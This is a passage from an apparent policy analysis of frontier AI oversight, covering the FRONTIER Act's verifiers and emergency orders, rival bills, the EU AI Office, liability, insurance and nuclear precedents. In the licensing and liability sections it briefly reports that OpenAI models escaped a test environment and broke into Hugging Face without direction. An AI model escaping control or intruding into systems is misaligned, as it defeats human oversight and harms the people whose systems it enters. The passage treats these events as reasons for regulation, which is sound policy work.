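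In the dispute between the Midas Project and OpenAI, an auditor could have found out whether staff had privately assigned the missing risk tiers. The delay until 2028 is a serious drawback because developers release several models a year, although the six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors sooner.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was the first detailed federal bill to combine private verification with a government power to halt models. Its three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, listed in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), introduced it on 23 July 2026. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

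| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; hire an auditor every year |
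| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

The second tier would cover some companies that are exempt from the main duties in California and New York, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in spending would fall into this tier, but a start-up with no sales would not, however much it spent, because the bill requires both sales and spending.

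A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from an overreaching agency. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could lower them.

In a large developer's annual audit, the auditor reports whether the company has complied with its own safety framework. This can uncover violations but reveals little about whether the framework is strict enough. Very large developers also undergo continuous assessment by what the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), which has to judge whether the framework and everything done under it are adequate.

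Under the bill's unusual definition, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "adequate" level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing an accident that killed 10,000 people would have an expected loss of 100 lives, but it could pass if a verifier believed it would speed up medical research enough to save 200. Many people would object to a private firm making that judgement, especially as the benefits may go to people other than those at risk. The definition also sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous model could pass if it were useful enough.

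### How a verifier would work

A firm that wanted to become a verifier would submit a plan to the Under Secretary explaining its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. A developer that hired the firm would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, covering internal use as well as public release. The developer could impose confidentiality rules, but the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

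The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft while the government waited. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to send a new report.

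The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

The bill's rules on lawsuits are much more lenient. After a disaster, nobody could sue a licensed verifier except over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, firms might refuse the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the protection leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

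The July text also gives the government no clear way to make a developer follow the verifier's recommendations until the danger becomes imminent. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but the bill does not plainly require it to carry out the recommendations. It could respond on time by saying that it disagreed.

### From a 72-hour referral to an emergency order

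If a verifier concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

1. **Notice.** The Secretary tells the developer about the danger and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
2. **Provisional order.** On a preliminary judgement, the Secretary suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The order lasts 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.
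3. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to request one. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a written finding with facts and reasons. This order lasts 90 days and is renewable for up to 90 days at a time, each time on a new finding.
5. **Court.** The developer can challenge a final order before a federal court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise.

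Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. Congress receives a copy within three days. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not evade the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

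These limits would make it hard to keep a model off the market indefinitely without evidence. They would also leave the government little time. If a developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the government would have only five days to issue a final order before the first order lapsed.

The hearing is the weakest safeguard because the Secretary who issued the order, or an officer the Secretary appoints, would also decide whether it was justified. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until there was a final one. A developer could therefore lose six weeks in a close race without a judge looking at the evidence.

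The word "imminent" may also limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster need not be close. A cautious Secretary would probably still wait for a clear emergency, but an aggressive one might act against any model with a material chance of causing a catastrophe.

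### Trahan's revisions of November 2026

The July bill would have stopped states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Under the bill, Illinois might have lost its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

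People who otherwise liked the approach objected mainly to preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill's earlier discussion draft the best federal framework yet, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* made a similar complaint about the July bill. Supporters of preemption could reply that the July clause was fairly narrow. It displaced state law only on subjects the act covered, and it spared general laws, consumer protection, and rules to protect children.

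Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated bill on 19 November. It would make three large changes:

- Federal law would be a floor, so states could keep or pass stricter rules.
- The government would assign evaluators to developers. Under the July text each developer would hire its own, and might look for an easy one.
- The government could order a developer to correct a problem, which would fill the gap between a verifier's advice and an emergency shutdown.

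These changes address much of the criticism but may have lost the bill Republican support. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that Obernolte, who led the original, was still in talks with Trahan but had not formally signed on to the new version. The original has also made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and was still pending there in September.

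### Licensing and the case for a public regulator

Other supporters of outside checks want the government to do more of the work itself, and often want it to approve a model before anyone can use it. The idea entered mainstream American politics in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable systems and have the power to take licences away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for licensing by an independent oversight body.

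The two senators proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a computing-power threshold to submit their models before putting them on the market. This placement makes some sense because the department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Their staff can judge whether a model's advice on such weapons is dangerous and see classified information that a private auditor usually cannot.

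*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) extends this idea to a common scale of hazards. Biologists already work under biosafety levels, which match each class of organism with required precautions, so a laboratory cannot decide for itself how little protection a deadly virus requires. Under the framework, government agencies would define similar levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies and observe developers while they are still making decisions, much as the Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built.

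A scale would give every developer the same thresholds, unlike existing frameworks. Six months seems optimistic, though, because biologists can classify a virus by how it spreads and whom it kills, whereas a model's abilities depend partly on the tools it has and how hard testers try to elicit them. A model's level on the scale might change when a customer connects it to a laboratory robot.

There is also a practical argument for the government to do the checking at first. Few firms can assess a frontier developer today, and new ones would need time to gain experience. The July FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and then gave very large developers a year from the first suitable licence to engage a verifier. Compulsory assessment could easily start more than 18 months after the bill became law, and would not start at all if no firm qualified.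 The bill's drafters evidently saw this risk, because they also required annual reports to Congress on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

Government evaluators could do the checking during this period and train people who later work for private firms. Some supporters, though, see the government's role as permanent. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no arrangement of private assurers can ever "substitute for that authority".

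### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, the same day as Trahan's revisions, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and public deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, the bill would leave states free to go further.

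Hashim and colleagues call the draft the first bill to deal directly with how fast AI improves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities or what resources go into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight. They read the draft as letting CAISI in effect forbid fully automated AI research, in which models build their successors with little human involvement. No auditor could impose such a limit. However, a limit on how quickly models gain abilities would be hard to enforce unless CAISI could measure those abilities reliably and predict roughly what a training run would produce.

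Its timetable is a problem. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a public regulator would take about as long to start work as the private verifiers in the July FRONTIER Act.

Under a licensing system, the government can leave testing to others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but private verification organisations would evaluate it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already argued for independent monitors inside the companies. An earlier Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care (a duty to take reasonable precautions against harm), but it would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let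 Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

### The powers of the EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, already supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the European market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

For the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Office can demand documents and question the developer. If that information is not enough, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can then require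 the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

A developer has to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, but it does not need a licence or approval before release. The Office is more like a food inspector, who can close a restaurant or take a product off the shelves, than a drug regulator, who decides whether a product may go on sale.

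OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, while xAI signed only its safety and security chapter and Meta refused. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance in another way. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is another sign of how few evaluators there are.

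The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will use them. Withdrawing a model from Europe would also not stop its developer from using it internally in California.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

A national regulator can do little about a dangerous model that a developer builds and keeps abroad. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which humans would always keep control of AI. The compact, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027.

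The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so it is more likely to produce a statement of principles than an inspectorate. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. For now, AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot order a company to hand one over.

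### Speed, expertise and capture

Supporters of private verification mainly argue that governments are slow and short of experts. Brundage and colleagues do not want to rely entirely on officials to keep up with the technology. A private firm can pay industry salaries, change its tests in a week and hire a specialist for one job. An American agency writing a binding rule usually has to publish a draft, take comments and answer them, which can take longer than the time between two model generations.

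That is a good argument for letting private firms design and run tests, but a weaker one for letting them set the standard, which should not need to change every week. Government evaluators also have some advantages in expertise, because they know about secret attack methods and can compare rival developers without having to win their business.

Both arrangements are vulnerable to capture, in which the checkers come to serve the company they are meant to check. A private verifier may soften its findings to keep a client. The July FRONTIER Act barred developers from tying an annual auditor's pay to the result, but a company could still hire a different auditor the next year. Trahan's plan for the government to assign evaluators would remove much of that pressure, although evaluators could still hope for a later job with the developer.

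A regulator depends less on any one company but can still give way to political pressure. The July bill gives its emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee who must consult the Under Secretary but need not follow the advice. A Secretary could spare a company close to the president or punish one that had criticised the government. The written reasons and court review would make such bias harder to hide when the Secretary issued an order, but they would not help if the Secretary saw strong evidence and chose not to act.

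Companies also try to influence the law before there is a regulator to enforce it. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Legislators need much of what developers know, but this episode is a reason to check what developers draft.

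### Legitimacy and who may halt a model

Even an expert and honest verifier has no mandate to decide how much danger the public should accept. The disagreement is sharpest here because the July FRONTIER Act asked private firms to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks. ARI and its allies want the government to set the standards so that voters can hold somebody responsible for them. Brundage and colleagues may hold a similar view. Their auditors would judge companies against policies, laws and best practice, and the government would give final approval to the standards for auditors. Public officials could reasonably decide what level of risk is acceptable, while experts in government or private firms judge whether a model stays within it.

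The main federal bills would all give the power to halt a model to the government rather than to private firms, but they differ on what happens if the government does nothing. The MONITOR Act would keep a model unreleased until the government approves it, while the FRONTIER Act would let the developer release it unless the government intervenes. An understaffed agency would delay safe models under the MONITOR Act, which would hurt developers and their customers, and would let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act. The choice between the bills therefore depends on which mistake would be worse and how good the agency is likely to be.

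Approval before release has one clear advantage: some releases, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be undone. Even a model that stays on the developer's servers may be hard to shut down if the company has not prepared for it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

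But approval before release can come too late if the company is already using the model internally. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, and requiring a licence to sell them would have made no difference. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover internal use and even training. To issue such an order in time, the Secretary would need to hear about the danger from the developer, a verifier or an employee within hours or days.

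## The view that existing law, liability and insurance are enough for now

A regulator that licenses or tests frontier models has to know what makes a model safe. People who would rather rely on existing law doubt that anybody knows this yet, and point out that a court does not need to know it in advance. After someone has suffered harm, the court asks what the company could reasonably have done to prevent it, and makes the company pay if it fell short. A company that expects this has a reason to take care, and can change its precautions as quickly as its models change.

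### The case against early rules

President Trump made the political case in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that American companies are racing adversaries for supremacy and "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and that fifty different state regimes would make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The only law he singled out was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. He also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so even he did not want to rely on existing law permanently.

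Industry groups, including the two that opposed SB 53, make similar arguments. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026.

The most careful scholarly version of this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy as electricity and the internet did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that rules written before deployment suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to foresee, and that such rules tend to lock in the products and business models that exist when the law passes. The 10^26 threshold may already be an example, since by CSIS's count it covers only two companies. Narayanan and Kapoor add that estimates of the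 chance of an AI catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude and are not based on data comparable to car-accident statistics. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Supporters of this view are especially wary of licensing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that rivals can match a leading model within months, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open weights, then online access, and perhaps research itself. The US government tried something similar with encryption software and eventually gave up. Supporters would rather spend money on defences that work no matter who builds the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing the security of hospitals and power grids.

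This is a good argument about misuse, where a licence burdens the toolmaker for someone else's crime, but it is weaker when a developer's own model does the damage. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without direction from any criminal, so a rule on internal testing would have burdened the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor share the view in this section on licensing but not on much else. They also support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and say only that liability "fares better" than rules made in advance.

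Whether regulation favours large firms depends on how the law is written. A compliance team costing $5 million a year would use 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual sales, and 0.01% at one with $50 billion. But California and New York exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from most duties, so the start-ups mentioned in Trump's order would mostly avoid them. China's own binding AI rules also weaken the argument that regulation would help rival countries, though a long American approval process could still reduce the United States' lead.

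### How liability is meant to produce care

A company must pay for harm it causes under *negligence* only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it must pay however careful it was. American courts mostly apply negligence and reserve strict liability for defective products and unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would probably have prevented. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat lost its cargo because it had no working radio. Tugboats commonly had none, but the court held the owner liable because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. An AI developer therefore cannot defend a weak safeguard merely by showing that its rivals' safeguards are just as weak. Kierans and colleagues also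 argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because a court can treat them as evidence of what a reasonable company does.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year, so the company ought to take it. Its decision will depend on how much it could pay in damages. Shareholders in a bankrupt company lose only their investment, so if the company has $2 billion, a $10 billion accident would cost them no more than a $2 billion one. The table shows that company's total expected yearly cost with and without the precaution.

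| Most the company can pay | Strict liability: without → with precaution | Negligence: without → with precaution |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100m → $80m | $100m → $30m |
| $4 billion | $40m → $50m | $40m → $30m |
| $2 billion | $20m → $40m | $20m → $30m |

A company that can pay in full takes the precaution under either negligence or strict liability. A company with only $2 billion saves money by skipping it under both rules. For companies in between, negligence works better, because a company that takes care avoids liability. This assumes that the court can tell which precautions were available and whether the company took them, which would be hard with a frontier model. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide this. Strict liability also makes the company pay for the risk that remains after it has taken care, which may lead it not to run a very dangerous project.

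Economists call a company that cannot pay for the harm it might do *judgment-proof*. Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. Google's parent company could pay for damage on the scale of NotPetya, but nobody could pay for another pandemic of that size. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest against the disasters that frontier laws were mainly written to prevent.

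Liability can fail to prevent an accident even when the company is able to pay for the damage. BP eventually paid more than $60 billion for the Deepwater Horizon blowout and survived, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent it. Its managers evidently did not think about the risk in financial terms, or did not believe the risk was real.

Proving liability is also difficult. If a terrorist used a model to help make a pathogen, the victims would have to identify the model and show that its help mattered. The developer could also argue that the terrorist's crime, rather than its own carelessness, was the cause. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators stay liable for harm by outsiders if their security was inadequate, and want AI developers to have the same responsibility. The law is not moving that way everywhere; the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early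 2025.

Courts have growing experience with smaller AI harms. Lawsuits involving AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures from the broker Gallagher in Carrier Management (2026). EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic and a Florida verdict of more than $240 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software. Neither case is much help in predicting how a court would handle a catastrophe.

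### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance could change the result in the table. If the developer with $2 billion had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it, so the $30 million precaution would pay for itself.

Insurance premiums encourage precautions only if the insurer can see whether the developer took them. If it can't, the premium stays the same either way, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the losses. Insurers call this *moral hazard*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the ways they reduce it: they leave part of the loss with the customer, inspect, charge careful customers less, make cover conditional on safety standards, and refuse claims from customers who broke the terms. Insurers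 have also paid for safety research. American car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

An insurer that covers several developers gains from safety work that benefits all of them, whereas a single developer would pay the full cost and share the results with its rivals. Trout therefore favours a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by the AI companies, which would cover only catastrophes. American law already exempts insurance from much of federal antitrust law, so a mutual might be a legally safer way to cooperate than direct agreements between developers. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he did the research before joining it.

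Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Trout himself describes insurers who, after a breach, brought in lawyers to stop investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account could help somebody sue. This reduced the risk of liability but made another breach more likely. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and finds that insurers never learned to verify customers' security well enough to discipline them.

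Leaving this to the market is also a problem, because the developer with $2 billion would not buy full cover unless it had to. It would be paying $100 million a year to avoid an expected loss to itself of only $20 million. Trout concludes that the useful kind of insurance is unlikely to appear by default and would probably need a legal mandate, which would go beyond existing law.

### What nuclear liability law shows

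In the 1950s, American companies would not build nuclear power stations while a single accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started. The act provided for up to $500 million from the government on top of the private insurance and capped total liability at the sum of the two.

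Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor operators. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, operators must contribute up to roughly $160 million for every large reactor in the country, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Above that, Congress has promised only to consider what to do. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) dates the operators' strict liability to the original act, but amendments in 1966 introduced it by making operators give up their usual legal defences after a major accident.

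The pool gives every operator a stake in how the others behave, which helps explain why the industry accepted INPO's inspections. The insurers also seem to have estimated the risk well. Trout writes that by the 1970s they put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year, which proved roughly right, while the estimate in the latest government report was one in 20,000. Serious safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but the effects of insurers, INPO and the NRC are hard to separate.

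Under the cap, a nuclear operator is not legally liable for damage beyond $16 billion, so the public carries the risk of any larger loss. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion.

A pool for AI would also be much smaller unless each member paid far more. The nuclear pool has more than ninety reactors. Five frontier developers paying the same $160 million each would raise $800 million, which is less than California's damage threshold for a catastrophic incident. To match the nuclear total, each would have to promise about $3 billion. The largest could afford that, and it would give them a strong interest in one another's safeguards.

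### Whether insurers will cover an AI catastrophe

Insurers seem mostly unwilling to cover severe AI incidents. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and told investors that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover such an incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

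OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that sources disputed the figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle claims instead. A developer that insures itself loses the regulatory benefit of being inspected by an outside insurer.

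Insurers are also pulling back from covering businesses that merely use AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has written three optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, and the insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for some kinds of policy. LaPorte (2026) writes in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. But in July, Carrier Management found that nobody yet knew how many insurers would apply the clauses.

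Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by accident. When they do, the insurer has taken on the risk without pricing it or asking for any precautions. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). For now, insurers are doing very little to regulate frontier developers.

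### What heavy regulation costs

Opponents of licensing often point to American nuclear power. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that reactors still under construction at the time of Three Mile Island typically cost two to three times as much as those already finished, after adjusting for inflation. Regulators changed the rules while companies were building, so crews had to tear out and redo finished work. In South Korea, costs fell over time, so nuclear technology does not have to become more expensive, and American institutions may be to blame for the American increase.

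Researchers disagree about how much safety rules contributed to the rise in American nuclear construction costs. South Korea also built the same few designs repeatedly under one utility, while American companies kept changing theirs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributed more than half of the American cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had an approved design and a licence before main construction began, and still cost more than twice their original budget. Unstable rules probably did serious damage in the 1970s, but they do not explain the whole cost increase. For AI, this history supports keeping a standard fixed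 during a training run more than it supports having no standard.

There are few good estimates of what the frontier AI laws cost. A study for the European Commission by Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that setting up a quality management system under the draft AI Act would cost €193,000 to €330,000, but that estimate was for products such as hiring software. Disclosure should cost frontier developers little, since most already publish safety frameworks.

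Delaying a model's release could cost a developer far more than any plausible bill for paperwork. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month. If waiting a month for approval of a new model cost it 5% of a month's revenue, the loss would be about $135 million. Anthropic also warns in its filing that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. Cost is therefore a serious argument against requiring approval before release, but a fairly weak one against laws like SB 53.

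### Bringing the incentive forward

One objection to relying on liability is that courts act only after the harm, and compensation is little use to people who have died in a pandemic. Supporters reply that the threat of liability influences companies before any harm occurs, as in the table. The threat works better if a company knows that a court will later be able to see what it did.

Kierans and colleagues therefore want developers to document their tests, their decisions and the risks they chose to accept. An engineer who has to record why the company skipped a test may find it easier to run the test. The record would also help a careful company defend itself and help victims prove their case against a careless one. But without a legal duty to keep records, liability can discourage companies from keeping them, as in cyber insurance, where lawyers preferred that findings not be written down.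 Existing law already imposes one such duty on companies that sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus, including any about safeguards in Anthropic's filing.

A *safe harbour* protects a company that follows an agreed standard from some lawsuits. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018, which gives a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence if hackers steal its customers' data. The company gains this protection when it takes the precautions, whether or not an accident ever happens. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for AI, in which a federal body would certify developers' practices and a cap on liability, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, would encourage developers to take part.

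The standard for a safe harbour may be set too low. In the tugboat case, the court could decide that the whole industry was careless. A generous safe harbour would take that power away from courts, and a developer that had met the standard would have little reason to look for risks beyond it. Somebody would also have to write the standard and check that developers followed it, which requires much of the same knowledge as the regulation the safe harbour is meant to replace.

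## Do lessons from nuclear power, aviation and oil carry over to AI?

Many proposals for frontier AI come from older industries. Safety cases came from nuclear power and spread after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, peer inspection came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and aviation supplied the main model for incident reporting. Whether these tools would help at an AI company depends on why they worked before. Reporting may have made flying safer because pilots could admit mistakes without losing their jobs, in which case AI engineers could probably do the same. But if it worked because thousands of nearly identical aircraft kept failing in the same few ways, reports would be less useful to a company that replaces its main product every few months.

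### How researchers have compared the industries

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, compares nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Behrens and Özcan started from the concern that advanced AI could do large, irreversible and poorly predictable harm to the public, including across borders. They chose these four industries because they can also harm the public and have well-developed ways of assessing risk. In all four, the government decides how much risk is acceptable, and companies must prove that they stay within that limit. As of late 2024, AI developers set their own limits and did not have to prove anything, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of normal practice. That is still largely true in the United States, since SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

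The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) looks at British regulation of medicines, food, finance, transport, energy and communications. The Institute chose these sectors because the rest of the economy depends on them, as it may come to depend on AI. Every sector has a regulator with statutory powers rather than relying on self-regulation alone. The briefing does not assess how effective the measures are, so it is better evidence of how governments regulate than of which measures work.

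Simpson and colleagues cover only aviation and nuclear power, where industry bodies had been key to improving safety. They drew four lessons from each industry, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, and concluded that voluntary bodies can do important work in AI too. This need not conflict with the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding, because INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, was voluntary but backed by a regulator.

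All three studies draw mostly on industries with mature safety systems, which is a sensible way to find good ideas but a poor way to learn how often they fail. Simpson and colleagues picked two industries where voluntary bodies had succeeded, so they could not have found that such bodies are usually useless. None of the three studies covers offshore oil, where the main industry body did a poor job of protecting safety.

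Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works on domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic, while those on an international agency for AI are much more doubtful. She argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a policy would not transfer. She also relays a warning from historians of the subject that nuclear power is a single case, which nobody can rerun under different rules.

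### Six conditions for the older regimes

The table lists six conditions that plausibly helped the older safety regimes, with a rough judgement of how far each industry meets them.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Offshore oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
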